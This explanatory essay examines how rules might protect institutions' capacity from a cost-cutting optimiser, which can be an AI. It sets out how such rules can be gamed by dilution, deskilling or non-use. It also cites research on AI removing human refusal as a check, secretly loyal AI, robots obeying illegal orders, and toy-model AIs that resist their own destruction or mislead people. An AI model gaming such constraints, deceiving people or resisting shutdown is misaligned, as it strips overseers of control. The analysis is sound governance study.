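# Protecting Institutional Capacity: Budgets, Staff, Jurisdiction, Information and Enforcement Power

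## What institutional capacity is and what it means to protect it

Institutional capacity is the ability of a court, a regulator, a tax office or a similar body to do its job. It differs from the body's formal structure, which includes its name, legal basis, offices and procedures, and from its function, which is what it does for society, such as settling disputes or catching fraud. A court established by statute to settle disputes can do so only if it has judges and clerks, money to pay them, a right to hear the cases, a way to obtain evidence and a way to make the loser comply.

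Political scientists study institutional capacity mostly to explain why some governments carry out their decisions and others do not. The idea is also relevant to deciding what to forbid a powerful optimiser, meaning any agent, human or AI, that searches for the best way to reach its goal within the rules that bind it. If a government gives an AI system a large task, such as cutting the cost of public administration by a third, and wants its institutions to still work afterwards, someone has to write down what must not change.

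In January 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models, published a constitution that it treats as the final authority on how Claude should behave. In it, Anthropic asks Claude to try to "preserve functioning societal structures, democratic institutions, and human oversight mechanisms". The word "functioning" refers to results, while "structures" and "institutions" could mean whatever exists on paper. Anthropic deliberately leaves most such gaps to Claude's judgement, but a drafter who wants a rule that an outsider can check has to specify whether it protects an institution's results or its existence on paper.

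### An empty court with a nameplate

Formal structure is the easiest to protect, because anyone can check whether a statute is still in force. A rule that protected only formal structure would forbid the optimiser to abolish the court, merge it or amend its charter, but would still allow the court to have no judges.

The World Trade Organization (WTO) has had an Appellate Body with no members for years. The body hears appeals in trade disputes between governments, and the treaty gives it seven members, three of whom sit on each case. Appointing a member requires consensus among the WTO's governments, and the United States has withheld its consent. Members' terms expired one after another from June 2017, and none were left by December 2020, according to *Issues Concerning the WTO Appellate Body*, a note from Japan's trade ministry. In September 2026 the United States blocked the selection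 of new members for the 100th time (Law360, *US Blocks WTO Appellate Body Selection For 100th Time*). The treaty still provides for all seven seats. The empty body even does some harm, because a government that loses before a first-instance panel can still appeal, and the panel's ruling is not binding while the appeal waits to be heard.

*Looking Like a State* (Pritchett, Woolcock and Andrews, 2012) describes a court that reached a similar condition from the opposite starting point. After the violence of the early 2000s in the Solomon Islands, an international mission built a state-of-the-art courthouse and jail that cost millions of dollars. Judges used the courthouse twice in its first year. Meanwhile, a backlog of 800 cases kept growing, magistrates visited infrequently, and officials received their pay only when funds were available. The islands had the form of a justice system but still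 lacked most of what one needs to function.

The three authors separate what institutions "look like" from what they "do", and they use the term isomorphic mimicry for copying a working institution's outward form without its function. ("Isomorphic" means having the same shape; the term comes from the sociology of organisations.) They argue that an organisation needs legitimacy with outsiders to keep its funding, and that it can earn this through results or by resembling bodies that get results elsewhere. Where funders reward new laws, modern organisation charts and completed training courses, resemblance is easier, and an organisation can rely on it for decades without getting any better at its job. Their evidence is a few cases they know well and international ratings in which the weakest states barely improve. It establishes that form can exist without function, but it is weaker on whether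 mimicry keeps those states weak.

The drafter needs only the first of these findings. A rule about formal structure gives an optimiser the same incentive that those funders gave ministries, because it rewards how an institution looks on paper.

### The same judgments with no court behind them

The natural fix is to make the rule protect the court's function, but that could let the government replace the judges with an AI system. The revised rule might require the court to keep deciding at least as many cases, at least as quickly, with no more errors. An AI system could do this by itself. It would read the filings and issue the judgments that the judges would have issued, under the court's seal.

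Fukuyama (2013), in *What Is Governance?*, argues against using results to measure the quality of government. He points out that time to trial and the rate at which a court clears its cases are easy to count but don't measure the quality of justice. Results also depend on the society around the institution. The Coleman Report, an American study from the 1960s, found that family and friends mattered much more to pupils' education than public spending did. An optimiser judged only on measured results can therefore improve the measure without improving the institution's work, or take credit for improvements it did not cause.

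Even if the measurement were perfect and the AI's judgments were just as good, Anthropic offers an objection that doesn't depend on results. People who seized power illegitimately have always needed soldiers to follow orders and officials to carry out policies, and when enough of them refused, the attempt failed. AI that can do this work removes that check by making those people unnecessary. On this view, a court staffed by judges also provided a group of people who could refuse, which counting its judgments doesn't measure.

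A more practical objection is that a government that dismisses its judges and later regrets it cannot simply rehire the old court, because good administrative staff take years to build up. Someone who finds neither objection convincing may fairly reply that the same justice for less money is an improvement, and that the rule on function served its purpose.

### The five inputs

If preserving an institution's formal existence protects too little, and the results it seeks can have other causes, the remaining candidate for protection is whatever lets the institution act. *State Capacity as Power* (Lindvall and Teorell 2017) defines state capacity as the strength of the causal link between the policies a state adopts and the outcomes it intends. The link is strong when adopting a policy makes the intended outcome likely and the outcome would not have happened otherwise. Resources can strengthen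 or weaken this link, but they are not themselves the capacity.

A researcher who infers a state's capacity from its good results cannot then use capacity to explain those results, because the argument would be circular. For this reason, Brambor, Goenaga and colleagues prefer to study inputs in *The Lay of the Land*. A drafter also has reason to prefer inputs, because an outsider can count inspectors or read a budget before anything has gone wrong.

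The definition, however, does not depend on who or what links p to y. Lindvall and Teorell treat the bureaucracy as a resource that the state employs, so if an AI system secures the same outcomes from the same policies, state capacity in their sense has not fallen. A rule meant to catch the replacement of people by AI therefore has to name the inputs themselves, including people.

Their list of resources has three main entries: revenue, human capital and information. Coercion they class as an instrument, something the state does with its resources. A single agency is in a different position from a whole state, because others decide what it may deal with and what penalties it may impose, and they can take both away. Its list therefore needs jurisdiction and enforcement power as well. (For American federal agencies, Freeman and Jacobs (2021), in *Structural Deregulation*, use an overlapping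 list of staffing, leadership, resources, expertise and reputation.)

An invented food-safety inspectorate shows what each of the five inputs contributes. It employs 100 inspectors. Each works 1,500 hours a year, and one inspection takes 30 hours, counting travel, samples and the report. The yearly total is

100 × 1,500 ÷ 30 = 5,000 inspections.

One inspection in ten uncovers a serious violation, which comes to 500 violations a year. The legal budget covers 500 prosecutions, so there is currently enough money to prosecute every serious violation the inspectors find.

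The budget covers the inspectorate's expenses, from salaries to laboratory tests and lawyers. A cut rarely shuts the inspectorate down; more often, it leaves cases unfinished. If the legal budget shrinks to cover only 200 prosecutions while inspectors still find 500 violations, 300 offenders will not be prosecuted.

Human staff bring judgement and memory as well as labour. An experienced inspector, for example, knows which cold store to open first. If an agency has 50 inspectors instead of 100, the loss is easy to see, because inspections drop to 2,500 and the violations found to 250. The loss is harder to see when novices replace the veterans and all 100 posts remain filled. Fukuyama treats the education and professionalism of officials as a critical measure of capacity, partly because trained professionals tend to keep to their own standards where nobody can watch them. Money cannot quickly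 replace this experience because, as Lindvall and Teorell stress, a state accumulates human capital over time.

Jurisdiction is the legal authority to deal with certain places, people and questions. If the legislature lets large meat plants certify themselves, the inspectorate loses its authority over those plants, even if it keeps its staff and money and stays just as busy inspecting corner shops.

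An agency also needs access to information, including the right to enter premises without warning, read records, and receive complaints and hospital reports. Punishment in particular depends on this access, because officials have to distinguish those who comply from those who do not. If restaurant owners gain a right to two weeks' notice, they will clean their kitchens before inspectors arrive. A smaller share of inspections will then uncover a violation, so compliance will appear to have improved even though the food is no safer.

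Enforcement power, finally, lets the inspectorate penalize the violations it finds through fines, closures or prosecution. Without it, an inspectorate that finds 500 violations can only send letters of advice. Fukuyama observes that enforcement power is absent from the sociologist Max Weber's classic description of modern bureaucracy, so an office can fit that description, recruiting on merit and following its procedures impartially, and still get very little done.

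### Having the inputs and combining them

An institution can have all five inputs and still fail to act. In 1996 a team under the economist Jean Drèze surveyed government schools in several Indian states and found 48 percent of teachers absent in the rural areas. From 2001 the central government put more money into school budgets and buildings, and hired and trained more teachers. Enrolment rose, but when the survey team returned in 2008, absence was again 48 percent. Pritchett and colleagues call that figure very preliminary, but national tests of basic reading and arithmetic also found no systematic gains. Fukuyama mentions an opposite case from Judith Tendler's research, a poor and under-resourced state in north-east Brazil that governed very well. He attributes such differences to factors like organisational culture. Neither case is a controlled comparison, and the Brazilian one comes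 second-hand, but both count against judging an institution's capacity by its resources alone.

The inspectorate can also lose capacity while its inputs stay the same. If its managers send inspectors to the nearest premises instead of the riskiest, the share of inspections that find a serious violation might fall from one in ten to one in fifty. The 100 inspectors would still carry out 5,000 inspections with the same money and legal powers, but they would find 100 serious violations instead of 500, and prosecutions would fall by four fifths. Headcount and budget figures would not show the decline. Capacity therefore depends on both the inputs and how well the institution combines them, but only the inputs are easy to write into a rule.

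Independence is also distinct from capacity. A minister who forbids the inspectorate to prosecute a friend's company takes over the decision without reducing the inspectorate's ability to prosecute. Fukuyama separates autonomy from capacity for this sort of reason, as do Lindvall and Teorell. A rule that guarantees all five inputs could still leave the minister free to interfere.

### What a capacity constraint has to withstand

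A capacity constraint is a rule that forbids an optimiser from reducing or replacing one or more of the inputs. A constraint that sets a minimum quantity is called a floor. For the inspectorate, a capacity constraint might require at least 100 human inspectors and money for at least 500 prosecutions, and forbid any narrowing of the premises covered, the right of entry or the power to prosecute.

Such a rule limits what the optimiser may do but does not require it to build up the inspectorate. Anthropic's hard constraints, the short list of things that Claude must never do, work the same way. They bar Claude from assisting a bioweapons attack but do not direct it to prevent one. The advantage is that the optimiser can always comply, if necessary by doing nothing. However, the inspectorate can still lose capacity through other people's neglect, even if the optimiser follows every rule.

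The two most important kinds of damage are hollowing-out and AI substitution. Hollowing-out is the loss of the ability to perform a function while the formal structure stays in place, as happened to the Appellate Body. AI substitution is AI doing the work of an institution's people while the measured results stay the same or improve, as in the court whose judges the government sent home. A capacity constraint blocks the crudest version of each, because it forbids the optimiser to dismiss half the inspectors or replace them with software. But it may still be open to gaming, which means meeting the wording of a rule while defeating its purpose. We therefore need to test whether a capacity constraint resists hollowing-out when the optimiser can still decide everything the constraint leaves out, including which kitchens the inspectors visit. We also need to test whether it resists AI substitution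 when all 100 inspectors can stay on the payroll while an AI system chooses the 500 cases that go to court.

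## Theory: when protecting inputs protects what an institution does

Managers have long faced a version of the drafter's problem. A manager who cannot watch every employee all day can check how people work, check what they produce (output control), or choose carefully in advance whom to hire and what resources to give them (input control). A capacity constraint is a form of input control that binds the optimiser.

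### When managers can check neither the work nor the results

The management scholar Ouchi (1979), in *A Conceptual Framework for the Design of Organizational Control Mechanisms*, starts by comparing purchasing and warehousing in the parts division of a large company. The purchasing department needed only 22 employees to buy about 100,000 different items a year from some 3,000 manufacturers, while the warehouse needed about 1,400 to store and ship them. Purchasers could put each item out to bid and learn most of what they had to know from the competing prices. Warehouse foremen had no similar measure, so they had to watch the workers and enforce rules. A foreman's own work is too subtle to supervise that way, so for that job the company did better to promote workers who already shared its aims.

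Ouchi generalises with two questions: do managers understand how the work produces its result, and can they measure the result?

| | Managers understand how the work produces results | Managers do not understand it |
|---|---|---|
| **They can measure results** | Check either one (the Apollo moon programme) | Check results (a fashion boutique) |
| **They cannot measure results well** | Check behaviour (a tin-can factory) | Select and train the right people (a research laboratory) |

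In the laboratory, it may take fifty years to find out whether a discovery is valuable, and nobody can write rules that lead to one. The company therefore recruits a few scientists whose long schooling has taught them what to care about, and mostly trusts them.

Much of the food-safety inspectorate's work is closer to the laboratory's than to the tin-can factory's, because prevented outbreaks leave no record and no manual lists which cold stores to inspect. In *The Problem of Defining Agency Success*, Wilson (1993) asks how other public agencies, such as police departments and prisons, can measure performance when their goals are "nonoperational", or too general to test. He begins with private schools, colleges and hospitals, which face the same difficulty. One possible answer comes from Ouchi's account of hospitals, which rely on doctors and nurses whose training certifies their integrity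 as well as their skill.

This is the best case that organisation theory offers for protecting inputs. If an outsider cannot verify an inspectorate's methods or its effect on public health, what remains to verify is mainly the quality of its staff. But Ouchi illustrates the argument with examples and does not test it, and it favours carefully chosen people, which maintaining staff numbers cannot guarantee. He adds that control through shared values works poorly when turnover is high. Ouchi and Maguire (1975), in *Organizational Control*, studied employees at five levels of hierarchy and found that supervising behaviour and measuring output were not substitutes, so one kind of control may not make another unnecessary.

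### What happens to work that nobody measures

Output control also does damage when it covers only part of a job. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom 1991) discusses the dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would give up on curiosity, creative thinking and good writing to drill whatever the tests covered. In 1989 a teacher in South Carolina went further and gave her pupils the answers.

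Their formal version concerns a building contractor, who divides effort between two tasks. The first, t₁, is careful and courteous work, which the homeowner cannot measure. The second, t₂, is finishing on time, which the homeowner can. The job is worth B(t₁, t₂) to the homeowner, and B(0, t₂) = 0, because a punctual job done with no care at all is worth nothing. The contractor receives

pay = αx + β,

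where x is measured punctuality, α is the bonus rate and β is a fixed fee. If α is above zero, a contractor who finds both kinds of effort equally tiring puts all of it into punctuality. Then t₁ falls to zero, and so does the value of the job. If α is zero, the contractor has no reason to prefer either task and will divide the time as the homeowner asks. A fixed fee is therefore the best contract, even though punctuality is measurable and even if the contractor does not mind risk.

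A salary paid regardless of measured results is a guaranteed input, so the theorem gives a reason to fund an inspectorate steadily instead of paying it for each violation it finds. But the theorem assumes that people will do a fair amount of work without a bonus. That is plausible for many inspectors, but it does not describe an optimiser ordered to cut costs, which already has a strong reason to favour one task over another.

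Holmstrom and Milgrom also argue that an employer can encourage a task either by rewarding it or by restricting whatever competes with it, and that restrictions make most sense where performance is hard to measure. They predict, for example, that a salesperson on commission will have more freedom to run personal errands in working hours than a bureaucrat on a fixed wage. A capacity constraint is a restriction of this kind. It can forbid the optimiser to save money by dismissing inspectors without anyone having to measure how well the optimiser serves public health.

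Rewarding the optimiser for maintaining inputs, instead of setting a floor on them, can lead it to pursue the inputs at the expense of the goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows this with a model in which an agent waits a long time in an ordinary state, passes through an intermediate step with a reward of −1, and reaches a goal worth a large amount M, after which the wait begins again. Suppose the designers also attach a reward of M/20 to the intermediate step because it leads to the goal. If the wait is long enough and M is large enough, the agent does best by staying at the intermediate step forever. It collects M/20 each period by the designers' count but loses 1 each period by the true one. Similarly, an optimiser rewarded for each inspector on the books could keep hiring inspectors without ever sending them out. A floor of, say,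 100 inspectors is safer because it gives no credit for the 101st.

### Fukuyama's four measures

Fukuyama considers four kinds of measure for governments (procedures, capacity, output and autonomy) and finds fault with all of them, including output, which judges governments by their results.

Procedural measures assess whether a bureaucracy fits Weber's description. Fukuyama objects that this description omits enforcement power, and that an office run on personal discretion sometimes responds faster and tailors its decisions better to the case.

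Researchers most often measure a state's capacity by the share of national income it collects in tax. This confuses what a state can do with what it chooses to do. The United States, for example, raised far more during the two world wars than it does in peacetime. A government can also waste what it collects, or fund itself from oil revenue or foreign aid without having built much of a tax office. Fukuyama also measures capacity by the professionalism of officials, which he thinks partly explains why developing countries' central banks became far better run after the debt crises of the 1980s.

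Output measures are the weakest. Two states with equal power to regulate may get different results because one faces a society better organised to resist. A police force can also reduce street crime by torturing suspects, which few people would count as good government.

Autonomy, the last of the four, depends on how many orders politicians give an agency and how detailed they are. Fukuyama expects performance to follow an inverted U, with agencies doing best at a moderate level of autonomy. Officials do badly when they have too many instructions, and when they have none they start to choose the country's goals, as the armed services of Imperial Germany and pre-war Japan did when they took over foreign policy. Autonomy is hard to measure because researchers mostly ask experts to rate it, and the experts don't agree on what they are rating.

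Fukuyama's argument supports using inputs to measure capacity more than it supports using them as a constraint. He rejects output as a measure of governance and keeps capacity and autonomy as a pair, but he wants to compare governments that are not trying to influence his comparison. A headcount may be good evidence of capacity until an optimiser has a reason to keep the headcount up and let everything else decline.

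### Equal resources, unequal abilities

The economist Amartya Sen raised a more basic objection to counting resources. In his capability approach to welfare, people with equal resources can still differ greatly in what they are able to do, because some are better than others at putting those resources to use. A bicycle, for example, is useless to someone who cannot ride. The things that make the difference, such as a person's health or the state of the roads, are known as conversion factors.

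Institutions have conversion factors too. Suppose two inspectorates each have 100 inspectors who work 1,500 hours a year. In a compact city, where an inspection takes 20 hours, they complete 7,500 inspections a year. In a mountain district, where driving raises the time to 60 hours, they complete 2,500. A national floor of 100 inspectors per inspectorate would give both regions equal staff but leave the city with three times as many inspections. Tendler's Brazilian state may be a real case of favourable conversion, though Fukuyama explains it differently.

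A drafter can avoid part of the problem by comparing an inspectorate only with its own past. If the roads and premises stay the same, 100 inspectors can do about as much this year as 100 did last year. This comparison fails when the optimiser controls the conversion factors. If it introduces a reporting form that adds 30 hours to every 30-hour inspection, yearly inspections fall from 5,000 to 2,500, even though the inspectorate has the same staff, money and legal powers.

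### Protecting abilities directly

Sen's remedy was to look at what people can actually do. AI safety researchers arrived at a similar idea while trying to stop agents with badly specified goals from doing irreversible damage. In *Conservative Agency*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) proposed attainable utility preservation (AUP), which penalises an agent for changing its own ability to achieve a range of other ("auxiliary") goals. Earlier methods had penalised an agent for changing the state of the world or for making some states unreachable.

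Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the best total score the agent could still earn on auxiliary goal i after taking action a in situation s, and let ∅ stand for doing nothing. The penalty adds up the changes:

Penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

The agent then maximises its ordinary reward R minus a scaled version of the penalty:

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × Penalty(s, a) ÷ Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

The number λ sets how cautious the agent should be.

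Suppose a robot earns 1 for reaching a door and has two auxiliary goals. It could score 10 on each if it did nothing. If it shoves a crate into a corner on its way, nobody can get the crate out again, so the first score stays at 10 but the second falls to 2. The penalty is 8, and with λ at 0.67 the robot's reward is 1 − 0.67 × 8 ÷ 20, or about 0.73. Going round the crate takes a little longer and lowers one score to 9, so the reward is 1 − 0.67 × 1 ÷ 20, or about 0.97. The robot therefore goes round without having to be told that crates matter.

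Turner and colleagues tried the method in five gridworlds, tiny simulated rooms made of squares. An ordinary learning agent pushed the crate into the corner and bumped into a person. The full version of AUP avoided the side effect in all five rooms, even with randomly generated auxiliary goals. The penalty covers gains in ability as well as losses because an agent that disables its own off-switch becomes more able to reach its goals, and a penalty on losses alone would not discourage this.

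One failed variant compared the world with its starting state, so in a room where a pallet was already moving, the agent stopped it. A floor written as "there shall be 100 inspectors" has the same defect, because it gives the optimiser a reason to block retirements. A rule against actions that take the number below 100 avoids this, because the optimiser can still comply by doing nothing.

AUP is now mainly of historical interest, and it measures the wrong party's abilities if the aim is to protect an institution. As *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) points out, AUP takes the agent's perspective. An AI system that can inspect kitchens itself could dismiss every inspector and lose almost none of its own ability to reach its goals, so AUP would hardly penalise it. That paper and the earlier *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of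 Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) measure people's abilities instead.

Drawing on Sen, they define a person's power as the capability to attain a wide range of possible goals. With their preferred settings,

power = log₂ Σ C²,

where C is the chance that the person attains a given goal, discounted for delay, and the sum runs over all possible goals. An official who could bring about any one of eight outcomes for certain would have log₂ 8 = 3 bits of power. If each attempt worked only half the time, the official would have log₂ (8 × 0.25) = 1 bit. The chances come from a model of how people really behave, including their mistakes, so the measure takes in some of the conversion factors that a count of resources misses. In combining people's power, the formula gives extra weight to those who have least.

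Heitzig and Potham mention that an AI system could follow a rule never to let total human power fall below its starting value, but they warn that every available action might break this rule. They mostly study an AI that tries to increase human power. In their toy models, it asks for confirmation before irreversible steps and makes binding commitments. It would also usually prevent people from destroying it, since they would lose its help, and it might mislead people about one another where false beliefs made them cooperate better. These results come from proofs and informal reasoning about simplified situations, and Heitzig and Potham call for independent attempts to break the approach.

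Whose power the AI protects also matters. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025), Yang, Cakmak and colleagues trained simulated assistants to increase one user's influence over a gridworld and measured how this affected a bystander's influence. Depending on the conditions, the bystander had less influence than with a reference assistant in 27 to 96 percent of the generated worlds. They define influence as how much a person's actions affect what happens next, so a bystander can lose it while every outcome remains possible, because someone else now decides which outcome occurs.

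This last distinction describes AI substitution well. In an inspectorate where software picks the cases for court, offenders still face prosecution, but inspectors have no influence over which ones. A measure of the staff's influence would show this loss, while counts of staff and prosecutions would not. Calculating such a measure for a real agency would require a trustworthy model of the agency, the people in it and the businesses it regulates. A drafter without such a model has to work with inputs and learn how an optimiser might get round them.

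### Starving a complement

The inspectorate is an invented model, so its numbers show what a rule permits and not how often anyone would exploit it. At 50 inspections each and one serious violation in ten, N inspectors find 5N violations a year. If the legal budget covers B cases, then

prosecutions = min(5N, B),

the smaller of the two numbers. With 100 inspectors and money for 500 cases, the result is 500. Suppose the only constraint is a floor of 100 human inspectors, and the optimiser has orders to save money.

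Inspectors and lawyers are complements, so each is of little use without the other. The optimiser can keep all 100 inspectors and cut the legal budget so that it covers 50 cases instead of 500. Prosecutions then fall by 90 percent, to 50, although the floor is still met, and even 1,000 inspectors would not raise them.

Theory gives some reason to expect that a cost-cutter bound by a single floor will cut whatever that floor doesn't protect. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model an agent with limited resources whose objective includes only some of the things people value. They prove that if the agent settles at a final state, everything the objective left out ends up at its lowest possible level. The theorem is about objectives rather than floors, but the cost-cutter has a similar incentive.

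The fix is to bundle the inputs into one constraint that sets floors for inspectors, the legal budget and anything else a prosecution needs, such as laboratory tests. The drawback is that money can no longer be moved when needs change. If better refrigeration reduced serious violations to 200 a year, the inspectorate would still have to hold funds for 500 prosecutions, and it could not spend the money for the other 300 on training. A drafter could tie the legal budget to the number of violations found, but then the optimiser could shrink the budget by sending inspectors to kitchens with no violations.

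Listing more inputs does not guarantee that an institution's work is protected either. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) builds on Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model and gives the agent an objective that includes every attribute people care about. Catastrophic outcomes remain possible under some conditions. By analogy, a list of every input would not determine how the optimiser combines them.

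### Dilution

Inspectors also have substitutes. Suppose the optimiser leaves the inspectors alone and adds 900 AI units, each able to do one inspector's work. The total rises to 1,000 × 50 = 50,000 inspections. People still do 5,000 of them, but their share falls from 100 percent to 10 percent.

The extra 45,000 inspections are a pure gain if inspectors are valued only for their inspections, but there is a loss if the point of having people was for them to decide something. At the old rate of discovery, the inspectorate now finds 5,000 serious violations and can still prosecute only 500. If it picks cases in proportion to who found them, only 50 prosecutions a year begin with a human inspector. That is the same number as when the optimiser cut the legal budget, although it has cut nothing this time.

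A share would block this, for example a rule that people must carry out at least half of all inspections. It would have to be combined with a floor, because one inspector and one AI unit would also satisfy it. A share can also greatly reduce the number of inspections. If 100 inspectors do 5,000 inspections, the AI units could do only 5,000 more, and the inspectorate would forgo the other 40,000. If those would also have uncovered a serious violation one time in ten, 4,000 serious violations a year would go unfound. To do all 50,000 inspections under the rule, the inspectorate would need 500 inspectors, five times its present staff.

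Applying the share to decisions instead of labour would cost less. AI units could take samples and check temperature logs without limit, while people chose the cases for court. But 100 people who must approve 5,000 files a year may sign whatever the software gives them. The rule would also have to guarantee them time to read, which would add back part of the cost.

### Lowering quality

Experts and beginners count equally towards a floor or a share. The optimiser could replace all 100 experienced inspectors with lower-paid novices who work just as fast but find a serious violation in only one inspection out of 25. People would still carry out all 5,000 inspections, but they would find 200 violations instead of 500. Prosecutions would fall by 60 percent, and money for 300 cases would go unused in the legal budget.

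Ouchi argues for selecting people, but a headcount fixes only how many there are. A drafter who follows him has to add quality terms, such as a requirement that at least 60 of the 100 inspectors have five years' service. Such a requirement severely limits turnover. If inspectors leave at random and novices replace them, ten departures a year would in the long run leave only 59 with five years' service (0.9⁵ = 0.59), putting the inspectorate in breach.

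Length of service is also only a proxy for skill, so the optimiser could dismiss the most skilled veterans and keep the least skilled. Formal qualifications are little better. Fukuyama remarks that hiring on merit neither defines merit nor guarantees that officials update their skills as technology changes. Practical tests would help, but someone other than the optimiser must write them.

### Non-use

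The optimiser can most easily evade these protections by leaving every input in place and ordering everyone to stand down. All 100 experts remain on full pay, the legal budget still covers 500 cases, and the inspectorate keeps its right of entry and its power to prosecute, but it carries out no inspections and brings no prosecutions. The floors, staff shares and quality terms are all still met, because none of them requires the inspectorate to use its resources or powers.

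Only a duty to act can close this gap, such as a requirement to complete 4,000 inspections a year. But that is output control again, and it has the problem Holmstrom and Milgrom describe. The optimiser can meet the target with 4,000 quick visits to corner shops and skip the meat plants. A duty to act also removes the guarantee that an optimiser can comply by doing nothing. If a flood closed the roads for three months, the inspectorate might have to break either the rule or its own safety standards.

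A weaker repair is to give staff a right to act, so that the optimiser may not stop an inspector from opening an inspection or a lawyer from filing a case on the evidence. This is still a prohibition, and it protects something close to what Yang and colleagues measure, which is whether the staff's own choices still affect what happens. It does nothing about inspectors who don't want to inspect. It also moves the inspectorate towards the end of Fukuyama's inverted U where officials answer to nobody, so elected politicians would need a way to overrule them that the optimiser could not use.

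Each of these repairs adds instructions. In his account of autonomy, Fukuyama thinks detailed rules help weak agencies, whose officials may be incompetent or corrupt, but hold back strong ones, whose professionals need room to experiment. The American passenger railway Amtrak could, in his view, be efficient and profitable if Congress did not require it to serve thinly populated rural areas. On this account, an inspectorate full of experts would lose the most under a full set of bundles, shares, quality terms and duties, although it also has the most capacity to protect.

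## Arguments over whether human staff are a check that AI would not be

Floors, shares and quality terms are expensive ways to keep people in an institution, and they are hard to justify if an AI system could do the work equally well. One argument for them is that people can refuse. A president who wants the food-safety inspectorate to close his opponents' restaurants needs an inspector to sign each closure order. The inspector might decline, spend weeks on the paperwork or call a newspaper, whereas software that follows its instructions would sign.

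The general argument has four steps:

1. Rulers cannot carry out all their own orders, so they need other people to do it.
2. Those people have consciences, careers and legal liabilities of their own. Some will refuse, delay or disclose an order they believe to be wrong.
3. Rulers who expect resistance will not give some of these orders in the first place.
4. AI that can do the work, and obeys whoever controls it, makes these people unnecessary.

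Few people dispute the first step. The second and third are empirical claims about how often staff resist and whether they resist bad orders more than good ones. The fourth combines a forecast of what AI will be able to do with an assumption about how developers will build it.

### Citizens, soldiers and officials

The broadest version of the argument concerns whole states. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that governments serve their citizens largely because they depend on them for taxes, labour and soldiers. This dependence may constrain governments more than elections do, though it is less visible. They compare a state that no longer depends on its citizens to a rentier state, which lives on oil or other outside income. Such a state taxes its citizens little, so it has less reason to give them a say, and it can buy the loyalty of the elite and the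 army. If AI came to produce most of the taxable income, other states would be in a similar position. This could happen without anyone planning a coup, because governments would adopt AI to save money and because rival states were doing so. Crime and petty corruption might fall even as citizens lost their leverage.

A staffing floor at one inspectorate would do little about this, because its 100 inspectors pay a negligible share of the state's taxes and supply none of its soldiers. The rentier comparison is also only an analogy, and Kulveit and colleagues rely on it without testing it.

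*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar for the research organisation Forethought, considers a deliberate seizure of power. It argues that a human workforce spreads power among many people, whereas an AI workforce could be loyal to one person. In one of its scenarios, a government rushes to buy robot soldiers during a crisis with a rival power. The developers train the robots to obey both the law and the head of state, but nobody decides which takes priority, so the robots carry out some illegal orders. Developers could also give a system a secret loyalty, so that it behaves lawfully in tests but later serves them.

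This version of the argument holds only if AI outperforms the best human experts in fields such as weapons design and strategy, and if armies or governments have put that AI to work. Full automation may not be necessary, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. The argument is a reason to keep people in the army and the police above all, since someone planning a coup would gain much less from replacing food inspectors.

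The version that best fits an ordinary agency comes from three legal scholars. O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter (2026), in *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, describe four ways in which AI could weaken the checks on an American president:

- **Resistance.** The law protects officials who refuse to break it, and a later president's prosecutors may charge those who do break it. By default, an AI system would have neither incentive to refuse.
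- **Leaks.** Americans learned of the My Lai massacre and the abuses at Abu Ghraib because people inside the government spoke up. Engineers would build government AI to keep secrets.
- **Speed.** An automated agency could finish an unlawful action before a court had time to stop it. Its victims would have to seek compensation afterwards, which is harder to get.
- **Attribution.** If an AI system hacked a rival politician, investigators might be unable to show that it belonged to the government.

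Only resistance and leaks depend on human staff. Even in an agency with no staff, a compulsory waiting period would give courts time, and a traceable identifier on every government system would help with attribution. O'Keefe and colleagues believe many of these risks could arise with systems that already exist or are under development. They do not oppose AI in government, and some want it to have a large role.

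### What the South Korean officers refused

President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law at 10:27 p.m. on 3 December 2024 and sent troops to the National Assembly, which had the power to demand an end to martial law by a vote. Its members did so at about 1 a.m., and the troops withdrew. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* cites that night as evidence for the second step, because various commanders refused orders. *The Professional Duty to Resist Unlawful Orders* (Won, 2025) examines the commanders individually, and most of their records are more mixed than the word "refused" suggests.

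| Person | What they declined to do | What complicates the account |
|---|---|---|
| Colonel Cho Seong-hyun, Capital Defense Command | Told troops to wait at a bridge instead of going on to the Assembly | According to prosecutors, he had first passed on the order to remove people from the building |
| Colonel Kim Moon-sang, who controlled flights over Seoul | Three times refused to let the troops' helicopters through | He refused because nobody clearly stated the purpose of the flight |
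| Colonel Yoon Bi-na and six other military lawyers | Objected to seizing the election commission's servers | Troops went to the commission anyway |
| Lieutenant Colonel Ryu Ga-young, legal director of the army's 1st Corps | Advised that a joint command post with the police was illegal; her corps sent no troops | Other corps sent theirs |
| Hong Jang-won, deputy head of the intelligence service | Did not help to arrest people as the president asked | Prosecutors have since charged him |
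| Cho Ji-ho, national police chief | Did not arrest lawmakers or locate the people on a list | He did send police to the Assembly |

Colonel Cho became the best known of them. The defence ministry gave him a medal, and the next president praised him in person. But Yu (2026), in *Special prosecutor indicts ex-Capital Defense Command brigade chief*, reports evidence that Cho told units at the bridge to leave their firearms in the vehicles, take their batons and go in to remove people. He did not tell them to stand by until around 1 a.m., about when the Assembly voted. That second order may have prevented a clash, but it can hardly have given the lawmakers more time to vote.

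A special prosecutor charged Cho in August 2026 with playing an important role in the insurrection. An earlier special prosecutor had judged the same conduct to be passive or a refusal, and had not prosecuted. In his defence, Cho says he took the deployment for an unannounced counter-terrorism drill and held his troops back on purpose, according to Asia Business Daily's *Do Not Cross Seogang Bridge*. The prosecutors who charged Cho also charged Hong, Jeong (2026) reported in Korean for the news site Wikitree.

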